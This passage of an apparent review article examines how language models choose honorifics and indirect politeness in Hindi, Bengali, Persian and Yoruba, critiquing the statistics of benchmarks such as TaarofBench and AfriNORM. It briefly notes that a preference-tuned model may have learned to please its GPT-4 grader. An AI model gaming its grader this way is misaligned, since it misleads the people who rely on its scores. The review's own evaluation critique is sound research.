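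GPT-4o's mistakes would be more serious if most of them were on one group. In Hindi, it missed about five honorific articles out of the 100. Such misses could explain the whole 14-point gender gap only if about four of the five were among the roughly 27 articles on women, which is possible but unlikely.

The reputation labels may also depend on the honorifics, because GPT-4o judged both from the same article. A plain pronoun could have led GPT-4o to label a subject infamous, which would exaggerate the effect of infamy.

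A simple program could provide a second check, since respectful verbs have recognisable endings in both languages. Jeong and colleagues used such a check in Korean to catch clear mistakes, but didn't rely on it to classify every sentence.

### Six models, and translation from English

Mukherjee and colleagues then tested six language models on 1,000 subjects, balanced by culture. The models generated text in some tasks and translated text in others.

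The models' preferences differed from Wikipedia's pattern, and the differences depended on the task, the language and the kind of person. This makes the problem harder to fix than a consistent preference, such as the one for *apni* for "you", which a developer might offset with a single instruction.

Comparing Wikipedia with the models' texts within one group, such as women, is more informative than comparing overall rates. The Wikipedia sample reflected what editors had chosen to write about, while the researchers deliberately balanced the 1,000 subjects. Because the mix of subjects differed, two writers with identical habits could produce different overall rates.

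Translation from English shows which level of respect a model uses when the source text doesn't mark one. "She was a doctor in Pune" could become the respectful *ve doctor thin* or the plain *vah doctor thi* in Hindi, and nothing in the English favours either. If a model uses *ve* when it writes directly in Hindi but *vah* when it translates the same facts from English, it has lost the respectful form in translation. If it uses *ve* both times, it has added the respect itself, either because of what it learned in training about the person or because it tends to use *ve* in general.

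Bengali pronouns don't show gender, but English "he" and "she" do, so a model translating from English into Bengali can also base the level of respect on gender. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns*, found that an early ChatGPT did this. They had it translate pairs such as "He is an actor" and "She is an actor" for ten occupations, on ten different days. In every occupation, it used the respectful *tini* for the men and a plain pronoun for the women. Either pronoun could be right for an unknown actor, but the sentences in each pair differ only in gender, so gender must have caused the difference.

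When translating from Bengali to English, ChatGPT had to choose a gender. Given *se* and one of 50 occupations, it always wrote "he" for 29 of them, including doctor, and always "she" for 11, including nurse. Together, the two patterns suggest that if a text were translated into English and back, a doctor and a nurse who were both *se* might become *tini* and *se*, even though the original showed them equal respect. Ghosh and Caliskan did not test the full round trip. Using "they" in English did not solve the problem, because ChatGPT translated it as a plural even when it referred to one person.

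Marking respect in Hindi can also hide gender. Savi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Fidelity in English-to-Hindi Translation*, found that translations often lose the gender stated in the English. One cause is the honorific plural, and another is the construction in which the verb agrees with the object. In their example, "She completed the project" becomes *usne project pura kiya*, which could equally be about a man. The translation also uses the plain *usne* rather than the respectful *unhone*, although the English doesn't indicate a level of respect.

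When the English stated a gender, GPT-4o mini kept it recognisable in only 11% of translations. Savi and colleagues improved this by generating several translations and selecting one that showed the gender, if necessary with an added word for "man" or "woman". In a human evaluation, the share that preserved gender rose from 10% to 81%, while fluency fell from 4.36 to 3.37 out of 5. The evaluators did not rate respect, which is an important omission because a system that avoids constructions that hide gender might drop an honorific plural to show that the subject is a woman. Hindi doesn't always force this choice, since the respectful *milin* ("met") is both plural and feminine.

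The study is from May 2026, but GPT-4o mini dates from 2024. Nobody appears to have published a retest with 2026 models to see which people they refer to with honorifics.

### Is Wikipedia a fair standard?

Wikipedia has no clear rules on honorifics in Bengali or Hindi, so its articles reflect the habits of many separate editors. They are useful evidence of how people write, but a poor standard for judging models. A model that matched Hindi Wikipedia perfectly would use plain forms for 32% of women and 18% of men, and a model that treated women and men equally would be better, even though it matched Wikipedia less closely.

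Mukherjee and colleagues also asked their native speakers which form they would use in a similar article. The Hindi speakers chose honorifics 81% of the time and the Bengali speakers 91%, both slightly more often than Wikipedia. The subject's gender made almost no difference to the Hindi speakers' choices, with coefficients of 0.12 for men and 0.09 for women. This suggests that good Hindi does not require the gender gap found on Wikipedia, although two speakers and 100 subjects are a very small sample.

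The researchers also report that the speakers, like Wikipedia's editors, withheld honorifics from infamous people. But only about one Wikipedia subject in a hundred is infamous, so a random sample of 100 would contain one or two. That is too few to show that the speakers share the editors' view, though they may well do so.

Writers can have reasons other than prejudice for showing people unequal respect. Plain forms for Dyer express a judgement that many readers share, and plain forms for a child are ordinary usage. Ranking a woman below a man, or a foreign scientist below a local one, is much harder to defend when their achievements are similar. In 100 articles from each of the Japanese and Korean Wikipedias, Mukherjee and colleagues found mostly neutral forms, which largely avoid the problem. Hindi and Bengali have no neutral "he" or "she", so the nearest equivalent would be to use honorifics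 for every adult, including Dyer.

A test could avoid settling who should be referred to with respect by giving a model the same biography twice, changing only the subject's gender or nationality, and counting how often the level of respect changes. Ghosh and Caliskan did this with pairs of sentences, and whole biographies would show whether the difference persists when the text includes the person's achievements.

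## Persian: ritual refusal and other indirect politeness

At the end of a ride in Tehran, the taxi driver may wave the money away and say "Be my guest this time". He expects the passenger to insist on paying, perhaps with "No, I couldn't possibly, please let me pay", and then he will take the fare. A foreigner who takes the offer literally and thanks him warmly is being polite by the standards of many countries, but leaves without paying the fare the driver expected.

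The driver is using taarof, the Persian system of ritual courtesy. He shows goodwill by offering something he can't really afford to give, and the passenger returns it by not taking advantage of the offer. Persian speakers also use taarof with food, gifts, compliments, seats and doorways. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) describes a three-step version for food, in which a guest refuses twice and accepts the third offer.

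Nothing in the driver's sentence marks it as ritual. If he were the passenger's cousin, he might say the same words and mean them. Speakers also have to judge when taarof is appropriate. For example, when an employee brings a traditional drink from home for everyone at a meeting, a chief executive who declines it out of taarof may seem disrespectful.

The Persian test is useful here because, unlike the Javanese and Bengali ones, it has a native-speaker baseline.

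### What TaarofBench asks

*We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl et al., September 2025) introduced TaarofBench, a set of 450 scenes on 12 topics. The researchers wrote 150 of the scenes, drawing on academic and cultural sources, and GPT-4 produced two variants of each. (The main text says there were 100 originals, but the appendix says 150, which matches the total of 450.) Five native speakers reviewed the scenes.

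Each scene gives a place, two roles, some background and an opening line, and the model has to generate the next line. In one, a boss gets up to pour coffee and asks an employee, "Do you want some coffee?" The employee should decline at first. About 70% of the scenes call for taarof, as this one does, and the rest call for a direct answer. GPT-4 then uses the scene and a written description of the expected behaviour to judge whether the model's line fits.

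The five models all date from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 trained further on Persian text. Nobody appears to have published a retest on 2026 models. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an October 2026 survey, still cites the 2025 result.

Thirty-three people also answered 30 of the scenes. Eleven were native speakers, 11 were heritage speakers (people who typically learned Persian at home while growing up in another country) and 11 were not Iranian.

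| Correct, % | Scenes that call for taarof | Scenes that call for a direct answer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 | 172.7 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 | 147.3 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 | 124.1 |
| The five models | 34 to 42 | 76 to 93 | 110 to 135 |

Even native speakers got only 81.8% of the taarof scenes right. This baseline is approximate, as the percentages fit 20 taarof scenes and 10 direct ones, which would mean that it comes from 220 answers by 11 people.

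### A habit of answering directly

The models do much better when taarof is out of place, but a tendency to answer directly could produce this gap even if they didn't recognise those scenes. Someone who had never heard of taarof and always answered directly would get every direct scene right and every taarof scene wrong. Someone who answered directly 60% of the time, whatever the scene, would score about 60% on the direct scenes and 40% on the taarof scenes.

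The table includes the sum of the two scores because someone who always responds the same way would total 100%, so a higher sum shows some ability to tell the scenes apart. Native speakers reach 173%, while the models fall between 110% and 135%, about the same as the non-Iranians. The models therefore have some sense of when to use taarof, but much of their success on the direct scenes could come from a habit of being direct. This interpretation is simplified, since an answer can also fail by being indirect in the wrong way.

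*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026), a paper about testing cultural knowledge, suggests that the models learned their habits from text in other languages, whose speakers expect different behaviour. The scores by topic fit this explanation. All five models did best on gifts, which people also refuse at first in Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette. They did worst on requests and compliments, where taarof calls for hesitation and modesty. This evidence is indirect, because nobody counted how often the models had seen such exchanges.

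Some forms of taarof also struck the non-Iranians as rude. In one scene, a host who has already offered chocolate several times says "I won't take no for an answer". Under taarof, the guest should accept a piece out of respect, even without intending to eat it. One participant wrote, "Excuse me? I said no!"

The separate scores are also safer to use than the combined ones. Sadr and colleagues report that DeepSeek V3 got 56.2% of all scenes right, but it got only 36.6% of the taarof scenes right. If x is its score on the direct scenes, then

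0.7 × 36.6 + 0.3 × x = 56.2

which gives x ≈ 102. DeepSeek V3 would have had to get more than 100% of the direct scenes right. Llama 3's combined score of 54.8% has a different problem. It equals the model's score on the part of the benchmark that the researchers later used for training, and including the remaining scenes brings it down to about 52%, level with the other models. The paper's overall ranking, with DeepSeek V3 first and Llama 3 second, therefore has little support.

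### Asking in Persian

The researchers translated the scenes into Persian, and every model improved on those that call for taarof. DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6%. GPT-4o gained 33.1 points, Claude 3.5 Haiku 25.2, Llama 3 12.8 and Dorna 11.0. (The paper says that DeepSeek V3 gained the most, but its own figures put GPT-4o slightly ahead.)

The larger models had evidently learned more about taarof than their English answers showed. The English prompts already said that the scene was in Iran, and removing that detail made little difference to the three larger models. The language of the prompt affected their answers much more. A tourist who asks in English what to say to a driver in Tehran may therefore get worse advice than an Iranian who asks in Persian.

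The gain may, however, come from the models judging the scenes better in Persian or from their refusing more often, which would also raise their scores on these scenes. DeepSeek V3's 68.6% is also not directly comparable with the native speakers' 81.8%, because the human scores are for the English version.

Training a model on more Persian text does not seem to have the same effect as prompting it in Persian. Dorna, a version of Llama 3 trained further on Persian text, scored 40.7% on the English taarof scenes, while Llama 3 scored 41.7%. Dorna also scored lower than Llama 3 in Persian.

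Sakhaeirad and colleagues found a more worrying change in a newer pair of models, Llama 3.1 8B and its Persian version, Dorna2. Their test, DivanBench, covers 81 Persian customs and superstitions, including taarof. For each one, they describe somebody following it and somebody breaking it, and ask the model whether each person acted according to Persian tradition. In one example, an elderly aunt enters a room and her younger relatives either stand up or greet her warmly from their seats.

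| Correct, % | Custom followed | Custom broken | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63 | 73 | 68 |
| Dorna2 | 91 | 30 | 60.5 |

After the Persian training, Dorna2 answered yes much more often, which helped on one kind of question and hurt on the other, and its overall accuracy fell by 7.5 points. Sakhaeirad and colleagues conclude that the training damaged the model's reasoning, but the averages suggest a milder interpretation. They think the yes answers increased because Persian text mostly mentions these customs approvingly, but they did not test this. All seven models in the study had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, and there is no native-speaker baseline.

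### Respect and closeness in one sentence

Persian speakers can also convey something about a relationship through grammar. Persian has two words for "you", the familiar *to* and the respectful *šoma*, which is also the plural. The verb normally matches. But someone talking to a beloved grandmother may combine *šoma* with singular endings, which expresses respect and closeness together. Mohammadi (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Double Mismatches?*, gives three ways to ask her whether she has taken her tablets:

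| | "Did you have your tablets?" |
|---|---|
| Close | *to qorshât ro xordi?* |
| Respectful | *šoma qorshâtun ro xordid?* |
| Respectful and close | *šoma qorshât ro xordi?* |

The third version would be wrong with a manager, because it claims a closeness that doesn't exist.

Mohammadi tested GPT-4 on six situations with an older relative. When told that the two had a close relationship, GPT-4 used the first form every time. When told instead that the speaker had grown up with the relative, it always used the second. Four native speakers mostly chose the third form for both versions of the prompt. GPT-4 seems to have picked up either closeness or respect from each prompt, but never both.

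This was a small pilot study of an old model, and Mohammadi acknowledges that the change in wording makes it unclear what GPT-4 was responding to. The study does identify a problem for automatic checks. Mixing *apni* and *tumi* in a Bengali letter is a mistake, but a program checking for the same inconsistency in Persian would flag a sentence that a loving grandchild might well say.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

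To test the effect of gender, Sadr and colleagues made 110 pairs of taarof scenes that differed only in whether a person was a man or a woman, with the same expected behaviour in both. All five models did better when responding to women, though the difference was statistically significant for only two. GPT-4o got 43.6% right with women and 30.9% with men, and Claude 3.5 Haiku got 46.4% and 32.7%.

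Some of the models' answers show why. In one scene, a woman offers to pay for dinner because her friend paid last time. GPT-4o correctly insists on paying, but gives the reason that the man customarily covers the meal, although the prompt had not given it a male role. In another scene, a woman offers a co-worker some of her lunch, and GPT-4o declines because sharing food would be inappropriate "given our genders". Refusing is proper taarof, but this reason could easily offend her.

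Answers are scored only on whether they meet the expectation, so an answer like this can count as a success. The models' scores of 34% to 42% may therefore overstate how well they understand taarof. Sadr and colleagues cite research suggesting that Iranians may use more taarof with women, so some difference could reflect real usage. That would not justify the stereotypes, which the non-Iranian participants also used.

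### Teaching a model to refuse

The researchers tried three ways of improving Llama 3. The simplest was to put 12 example exchanges in the prompt, one for each topic. The second was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on good answers. The third was Direct Preference Optimization, a form of preference tuning. Both kinds of training used 532 labelled examples.

They kept 105 scenes for testing. The table gives the published percentages together with the counts that they imply.

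| Llama 3, correct answers | Taarof (78 scenes) | Direct (27 scenes) |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 29 (37.2%) | 17 (63.0%) |
| 12 examples in the prompt | 45 (57.6%) | not given |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 46 (59.0%) | 21 (77.8%) |
| Preference tuning | 62 (79.5%) | 19 (70.4%) |

Preference tuning was clearly the most effective method on taarof. Putting 12 examples in the prompt worked surprisingly well, scoring one scene lower than supervised fine-tuning. It also requires no training, so anyone who writes prompts could use it.

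Llama 3's score on the direct scenes rose slightly with both kinds of training. It should have collapsed if the model had improved on taarof just by learning to refuse everything. Before training, its taarof and direct scores on these test scenes added up to 100, no better than if it had always responded the same way. After preference tuning, they added up to 150, close to the heritage speakers' 147.

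Sadr and colleagues describe the 79.5% as approaching the native speakers' 81.8%, which is probably too generous. The test is small, and its 105 scenes come from only 35 originals because they kept each original together with its variants. The tuned model also scored just 68.4% on the taarof scenes it had trained on. Models normally do better on scenes they have already seen, so the higher test score is probably partly luck. Across both sets, the model scored 71%.

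The model may also have learned to write answers that GPT-4 rates highly, since GPT-4 wrote some of the training answers, helped label others and then graded the test. In one test scene, a friend offers to buy popcorn at the cinema, and the preference-tuned model objects, "You're a guest in our home". GPT-4 passed this answer because insisting is right for taarof, but a host wouldn't say this at a cinema. A panel of native speakers could rate the tuned model's answers to show how often GPT-4 passes unsuitable ones.

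Some of the expectations would also be risky for an assistant to follow. In one scene, a boss suggests sushi to an employee who is allergic to seafood. The tuned model accepts and says it will look for a restaurant that serves sushi without seafood. This counts as a failure because the employee is expected to keep dietary needs private at first. An Iranian employee might well keep quiet, but an assistant drafting the reply should at least make sure the allergy is mentioned before dinner.

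Sadr and colleagues leave open how training a model on one culture's norm affects its behaviour in others. A tuned model might start declining coffee in scenes set in Copenhagen, where the host would take the refusal at face value. Running the same scenes with only the country changed would test this.

### Scoring what nobody says outright

Automatic scoring is attractive because native speakers are expensive, but ordinary politeness classifiers don't work for taarof. Sadr and colleagues ran Llama 3's answers through Polite Guard, an open classifier from Intel that sorts text into four levels of politeness. It rated 84.5% of them polite or somewhat polite, while only 41.7% met Persian expectations. Even if every appropriate answer was among those that the classifier approved, fewer than half of the approved answers were appropriate:

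41.7 / 84.5 ≈ 0.49

A typical approved answer is "Thank you so much for offering, I'd love to try some". The classifier correctly rates this as polite by English standards, but it doesn't measure what an Iranian host would notice. A developer who used it to check a Persian assistant would therefore get a reassuring score even though the assistant would embarrass many users.

GPT-4 did much better as a judge. Sadr and colleagues labelled 50 answers by hand, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 47, or 94%. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 98%. GPT-4 also had an easy task, because the prompt told it the right behaviour. It had to recognise whether an answer declined the coffee, but didn't need to know that an employee should decline. The 94% agreement is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-4 would judge taarof without that help.

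A judge without such help can do very badly. In a November study, *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a model judge to label how politely agents spoke in the party game Werewolf. They first checked the judge on 135 English remarks from the feedback scenarios that Zhao and Hawkins had collected. It identified all 31 blunt remarks but only 1 of the 14 indirect criticisms.

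Li and colleagues attribute the gap to missing information. The people who labelled the remarks knew what the speaker really thought, but the judge did not have this information. If someone says "It was interesting" about a recital they privately rate 0 out of 3, the remark is clearly a criticism, but it could be sincere if they enjoyed the recital.

This explanation is partly convincing, since a person who saw only "It was interesting" would often be unsure too. But Li and colleagues do not report repeating the test with the ratings supplied, or asking people to label the remarks without them. Either would show how much of the failure came from missing information and how much from the judge.

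Their own rewrites show how much indirect speech leaves out. They had a model turn 13 remarks from the game into indirect ones, and two researchers agreed that the meaning had survived in only one. The exact count is uncertain because the two often disagreed. In one rewrite, an accusation that a player looked like a wolf protecting a partner became "I'll leave it to everyone else to decide what that pattern usually means", which clearly loses the accusation.

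Experts who reviewed a model's judgements for *T-FIX* (2025), a study of machine-written explanations, found a similar weakness. They agreed with the model about "please" and "thank you", but thought it gave too much weight to phrases such as "I think" and "could you", which aren't always signs of politeness. They trusted it less on indirect or culturally specific politeness.

The best option so far is to tell the judge the expected behaviour, which it cannot infer, as in the TaarofBench prompt. But a native speaker has to write this down for every scene, so the method does not extend to ordinary conversations, where nobody has decided the right reply in advance.

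Indirectness also makes refusals harder for the judge to detect. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which several governments' AI safety institutes tested how two older open models responded to harmful requests in ten languages. In Farsi (Persian), the models often began with an explanation or offered a legal alternative, where in English they would begin with "I cannot". The judge missed Farsi refusals unless they came at the start of the answer. It missed even explicit ones in the middle, so position was part of the problem as well as indirectness. The judge disagreed with the human annotator on 8.9% of the Farsi evaluations, but some of those disagreements may be the annotator's mistakes, since there was only one annotator.

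## Yoruba: respect for elders and greetings

Yoruba has over 40 million speakers in Nigeria, Benin and Togo. They use a plural pronoun for one person who is older or higher in status. For example, they welcome a friend with *káàbọ̀* and their mother with *ẹ káàbọ̀*, which adds the plural "you". Nobody appears to have published a test of whether language models choose the right pronoun. The closest tests cover Yoruba customs and the translation of greetings into English, and a model can do well on either without choosing between the Yoruba pronouns.

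The wrong pronoun can cause lasting offence. Agwuele (2024), in *Grayness Is Aged, Bearded Is Adult*, describes Mr Ola, a Yoruba man of nearly 60 in Illinois, who volunteered at his church under a woman at least 20 years younger. She called him Ola and used *o*, the singular "you". He had no grey hair and still played football, so she probably thought he was about her age. He put up with this for a long time, then told her that at his age he should perhaps make way for younger volunteers. She knelt, called him "sir", and used the respectful *ẹ* from then on.

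Her mistake was sociopragmatic, because she knew both pronouns but misjudged the relationship. He corrected her indirectly, without mentioning the pronoun.

### Who gets the plural

COERLL's *Yorúbà Yé Mi* (2012), a University of Texas textbook, gives these forms:

| | One friend or junior | One senior, or several people |
|---|---|---|
| "you" | *o* | *ẹ* |
| "you" (emphatic) | *ìwọ* | *ẹ̀yin* |
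| "your" | *rẹ* | *yín* |
| "he" or "she"; "they" | *ó* | *wọ́n* |

Ajayi and Balogun (2014), in *Politeness in the Yoruba and French Languages*, count four honorific pronouns in Yoruba and only one in French. One reason for the difference is that Yoruba speakers also use the honorific plural for people who are absent. The answer to *Bàbáà rẹ ńkọ́?* ("How is your father?") is *Wọ́n wà*, literally "They are", which would also be the answer to a question about several younger siblings. A model translating "He is fine" into Yoruba therefore needs context about who "he" is, because the singular *ó* would be disrespectful for the speaker's father.

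Seniority depends on more than age. Adebayo (2022), in *Women's Language or Powerless Language*, lists seven rankings, including parents over children, husbands over wives and people in authority over those under them. A wife also ranks below any of her husband's relatives who were born before the wedding. According to Agwuele, even a day-old baby in the household outranks a new bride. The second-born of twins is the senior, because elders send juniors on errands and the first-born is said to have been sent out to see whether the world was fit to live in.

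These rankings can conflict. Oyetade (1995), in *A sociolinguistic analysis of address forms in Yoruba*, found that age overrides rank when two people talk. Adebayo points out that the chiefs of Ife address their king in the plural, although he is far younger than most of them. Both can be right if kings are an exception. Adebayo expects an older driver and a younger manager to negotiate, so a test item about them might not have a single right answer.

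Speakers can also use the singular "you" as a deliberate challenge. Adebayo's examples come from a 2005 film about Ẹfúnsetán Aníwúrà, a powerful chief in 19th-century Ibadan. In one scene, an angry chief asks the king *Ààrẹ, kí ni mo ṣe fún ọ gan-an?*, "Ààrẹ, what exactly did I do to you?", using *ọ*, the singular object form of "you". The king responds by ordering the destruction of the chief's house. A film script is weaker evidence than recorded conversation, but it shows what an audience would recognise as an insult.

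Names follow similar rules, and they also depend on who is listening. Salami, in *Deference and subordination*, asked 60 married women in Ile-Ife what they called their husbands. Of the 60, 36 had used his first name while courting. After marriage, 19 used it when alone with him, but only 4 did in front of his parents, where most used a name such as *Baba Tomi*, "Tomi's father". A test scene that specifies only the speaker and the hearer would leave out who else is present, which these women take into account.

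Usage also varies by region, so an answer key for standard Yoruba may not suit every speaker. Abiodun (1992) uses the dialects of Ondo, Owo and Oyi as a case study in *On the restricted spread of the honorific pronoun in Yoruba*.

### Greetings, and how to contradict an elder

Yoruba speakers have a greeting for almost any situation. Most consist of *kú* followed by the occasion, and some combinations have merged into one word:

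| Greeting | When to say it |
|---|---|
| *káàárọ̀* (*kú* + *àárọ̀*, "morning") | in the morning |
| *kú òtútù* | in cold weather |
| *kúuṣẹ́* | to someone working |
| *kúùjókòó* | to someone sitting down |
| *kúulé* | to someone at home, when one returns |

Yoruba speakers put *ẹ* before a greeting when addressing an elder or more than one person. In COERLL's dialogues, a boy called Tádé says *Ẹ káàárọ̀ o, bàbá* to his father, who answers *Káàárọ̀ o, Tádé*. Traditionally, a boy also prostrates himself when greeting an elder, and a girl kneels. In another dialogue, a mother says *Ẹ káàárọ̀ o* to her two children, where *ẹ* marks the plural rather than respect.

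Juniors must be careful about contradicting their elders. Farinde, Omolaiye and Farinde, in *A Pragmatic Analysis of Cultural Influence on Politeness Markers*, recorded a father accusing his son of stealing money. The son replied that it was not so, and that his father had given the money to his mother that morning and forgotten. The father then remembered. The son corrected the facts without calling the accusation a lie, in keeping with a saying that an elderly person does not tell lies. He also used *ẹ* throughout, while his father used the singular.

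Proverbs let people criticize indirectly. Agwuele describes the ability to "wrap" meaning in them as a mark of an elder. According to one proverb, the younger person does not give the older person history lectures. An uncle could quote it to a nephew who keeps correcting his stories, and the nephew would have to work out that it was about him.

### The AfriNORM questions

*AfriNORM* (Gali, Belay and colleagues, 2026) includes 65 multiple-choice questions about Yoruba norms, each in English and Yoruba. Every question has three options: a correct answer, a culturally neutral answer, and an invented custom that mixes parts of real customs with made-up details. The neutral answer is based on what a model such as ChatGPT answers when the cultural cues are removed from the question.

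In one question, Ade is sitting in a chair when an elder enters and does not greet him. What is Ade's obligation?

- A: He must greet the elder at once, because a junior always greets a senior first.
- B: He may wait, because the person entering usually greets those already seated.
- C: He must not greet the elder until the elder acknowledges him.

A is correct, B is the neutral answer and C is the invented custom. The question tests a real difference, since B would be reasonable in many countries. But someone who knew nothing about Yoruba customs might choose A, because the question asks for an obligation and B describes only what is permitted. Gali and colleagues did not give the questions to Yoruba speakers or to outsiders, so nobody knows how many of the questions a good guesser could answer.

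They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2025 or earlier. Nobody appears to have published a retest on 2026 models. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Correct | Neutral | Invented custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, English | 64 (98.5%) | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5, Yoruba | 58 (89.2%) | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, English | 62 (95.4%) | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Yoruba | 58 (89.2%) | 2 | 5 |
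| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 55 (85.9%) | 6 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Yoruba | 34 (52.3%) | 6 | 25 |

(Llama's English answers add up to only 64, so one is missing.)

All three models did worse in Yoruba, and nearly all the additional errors were made-up customs. By contrast, models handled taarof better when prompted in Persian. This may be because there is much more text in Persian, but the Persian test also required models to write a reply rather than choose one.

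### How much the drop means

GPT-5's fall of nine points is a net loss of six questions. Suppose that the question it missed in English was also one of the seven it missed in Yoruba. Then six answers changed between the languages, all for the worse. If language made no difference, six changes would all go the same way with a probability of

2 × (1/2)^6 ≈ 3%

If the missed questions did not overlap, seven answers got worse and one got better. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 7% of the time, so the drop is probably real. Gemini's loss of four questions is weaker evidence, but Llama's loss of 21 is far too large to be luck.

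Gali and colleagues describe Llama's 52.3% as barely above chance. Random guessing among the three options would get about 22 of the 65 questions right, and would reach Llama's 34 only about once in a thousand attempts. But Llama may have been guessing between just two of the options. It chose the neutral answer only six times, and its other 59 answers were 34 correct customs and 25 invented ones. Tossing a coin for each of those 59 would get at least 34 right about one time in seven. Llama may have been able to distinguish answers that sounded Yoruba from the neutral one, but not real customs from invented ones. Gali and colleagues raise a similar possibility and leave it for future work.

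They attribute the drop mainly to cultural confusion. The models identified most of the customs correctly in English, so that can't mean ignorance of the customs. A simpler explanation for many of the errors is that the models only partly understood the Yoruba text. Testing the models with the scenario in English and the options in Yoruba, and then the reverse, would show which part they misread.

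The order of the answers is another possible cause. Gali and colleagues say that they put the correct answer first when writing the questions, and they don't mention shuffling. In the question about Ade, the order is correct, neutral, invented. If most questions kept this order, a model that defaulted to A would score too high, and one that defaulted to C would seem biased towards invented customs. However, A appears to be the neutral answer in the other question they print, so the order was not always the same.

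That other question has a different problem, in that it seems to have two suitable answers. A man comes home and finds his wife sitting down, and the model has to choose his greeting. Going by Llama's explanations, B is *ẹ kú ilé* and C is *ẹ kú ìjókòó*. COERLL's definitions support both, since she is at home and seated. In English, Llama chose C but wrongly explained it as "Welcome, I have returned". In Yoruba, it chose A, a general greeting that it described as affectionate. The paper does not give the correct answer.

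Only two of the benchmark's 11 categories, respect and greetings, are mainly about treating other people politely. The others include food, oaths, pregnancy, death and the natural world. If the questions were spread evenly, respect and greetings would have about 12 questions in total, but the paper does not report the number of questions or the score for each category. Each question stands alone, so the results do not show how a model refuses a request in Yoruba or whether it keeps to its answer when a user objects.

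### Knowing the rule and using the pronoun

A model could answer the question about Ade correctly and still greet the elder with *káàárọ̀* instead of *ẹ káàárọ̀*. The options describe what Ade should do, so the model never has to write the greeting. The question about the wife doesn't test the pronoun either. All three Yoruba greetings that Llama quotes begin with *ẹ*, although by Adebayo's rankings a husband would use the singular to his wife. The question writer may just have used the form people usually cite.

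The Igbo study found that models can score well on multiple-choice questions but still write poor answers, so the pronoun needs its own test. This would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could give a model a scene and ask it to write "Do you want to eat?" in Yoruba, which is *Ṣé o fẹ́ jẹun?* to a friend and *Ṣé ẹ fẹ́ jẹun?* to a grandmother. Only one word changes, so a program could check the answer, and Yoruba speakers could provide a baseline.

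Checking longer texts would be harder. A command to a friend has no pronoun, so "sit down" is *jókòó*, but to an elder it is *ẹ jókòó*. A program that searched for *o* would miss the disrespect in a bare *jókòó* said to an elder. It would also have to tell the respectful *ẹ* from the ordinary plural *ẹ*. Many people leave out accents, which makes *o* ("you") look the same as *ó* ("he" or "she").

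Existing human evaluations of Yoruba translation don't fill the gap. In *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025), seven native speakers rated translations between English and Yoruba for meaning and fluency, and those rating Yoruba also judged the accent marks. The rating guide in *Voices Unheard* (2024), a study of regional dialects, covers fluency and meaning. Neither lists respect as a separate criterion. A rater might lower the fluency score for a sentence that calls a headteacher *o*, but the score wouldn't show why.

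In the closest study with native-speaker ratings, *ε kú &lt;mask&gt;*, Akinade, Alabi and colleagues (2023) tested the opposite direction by having systems translate 240 Yoruba sentences containing greetings into English. The word *kú* also means "die", and Google Translate turned one good-morning greeting into "Die every day, and die at this time". It translated a friend's congratulations on escaping danger as "You are dead my friend".

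Three Yoruba speakers judged whether each translation preserved the greeting. Google Translate succeeded in 11% of cases and Meta's NLLB in 9%. M2M-100, another translation model, improved from 5% to 35% after training on 600 examples. Its BLEU score rose from 4.3 to 29.7, nearly as high as Google Translate's 31.1 on film dialogue, though it still lost about two thirds of the greetings.

These are comprehension failures from January 2023, so current systems may do much better. The study also can't show whether a system would choose the right pronoun, because *o kú* and *ẹ kú* can both be translated as the same English greeting.

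### Wording and intent in Nigerian English and Pidgin

No comparable test seems to exist for indirect speech in Yoruba, but *The Register Gap* (Achi, June 2026) tested models on standard English, Nigerian English, Nigerian Pidgin and mixtures of the last two. It used 30 invented remarks, nearly all with a description of the situation. For example, "You don try well well" is warm praise at a graduation but sarcasm when a customer says it to a mechanic who has returned a car still faulty for the third time.

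Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the speaker's intent in 26 of the 30 remarks, but the surface sentiment (how positive or negative the words sound on their own) in only 20. On the ten remarks whose intent was the opposite of their wording, it got eight right, and nine with detailed instructions. These results are evidence against Achi's argument that models fail on such remarks because they miss the context. The model seems to read intent well when somebody has described the situation, which fits Li and colleagues' view that their model judge missed indirect criticism because it lacked this information. Achi acknowledges that real posts come with much less context.

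The model was worse at naming the variety of English or Pidgin, which Achi calls the register. It got 10 of 30 right, and 22 when the prompt defined each variety. Since Achi wrote all the labels alone, part of that gain may come from the model matching Achi's own distinctions between varieties.

GPT-5 scored 67.8 overall and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.4, both below Flash's 73.2. Achi concludes that a more capable model is not necessarily more culturally competent. That may be true, but 30% of the overall score depends on rating the risk to an organisation and recommending a public-relations response. The paper does not give separate intent scores for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they may have understood the speakers as well as Flash did and lost points on the public-relations advice.

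## Cebuano and Filipino: what existing tests cover

Tagalog speakers, like Yoruba speakers, address one respected person with a plural pronoun, and they also add a particle, *po*. Cebuano, which over 28 million people speak in the central and southern Philippines, traditionally has neither. Filipino, the national language, is a standardised form of Tagalog. Training data probably contains more Filipino than Cebuano, so a model could use Tagalog politeness forms when writing Cebuano. Three recent benchmarks, FilBench, Kalahi and Batayan, can't show whether this happens, because none of them includes a task that requires writing in Cebuano.

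### Respect with and without *po*

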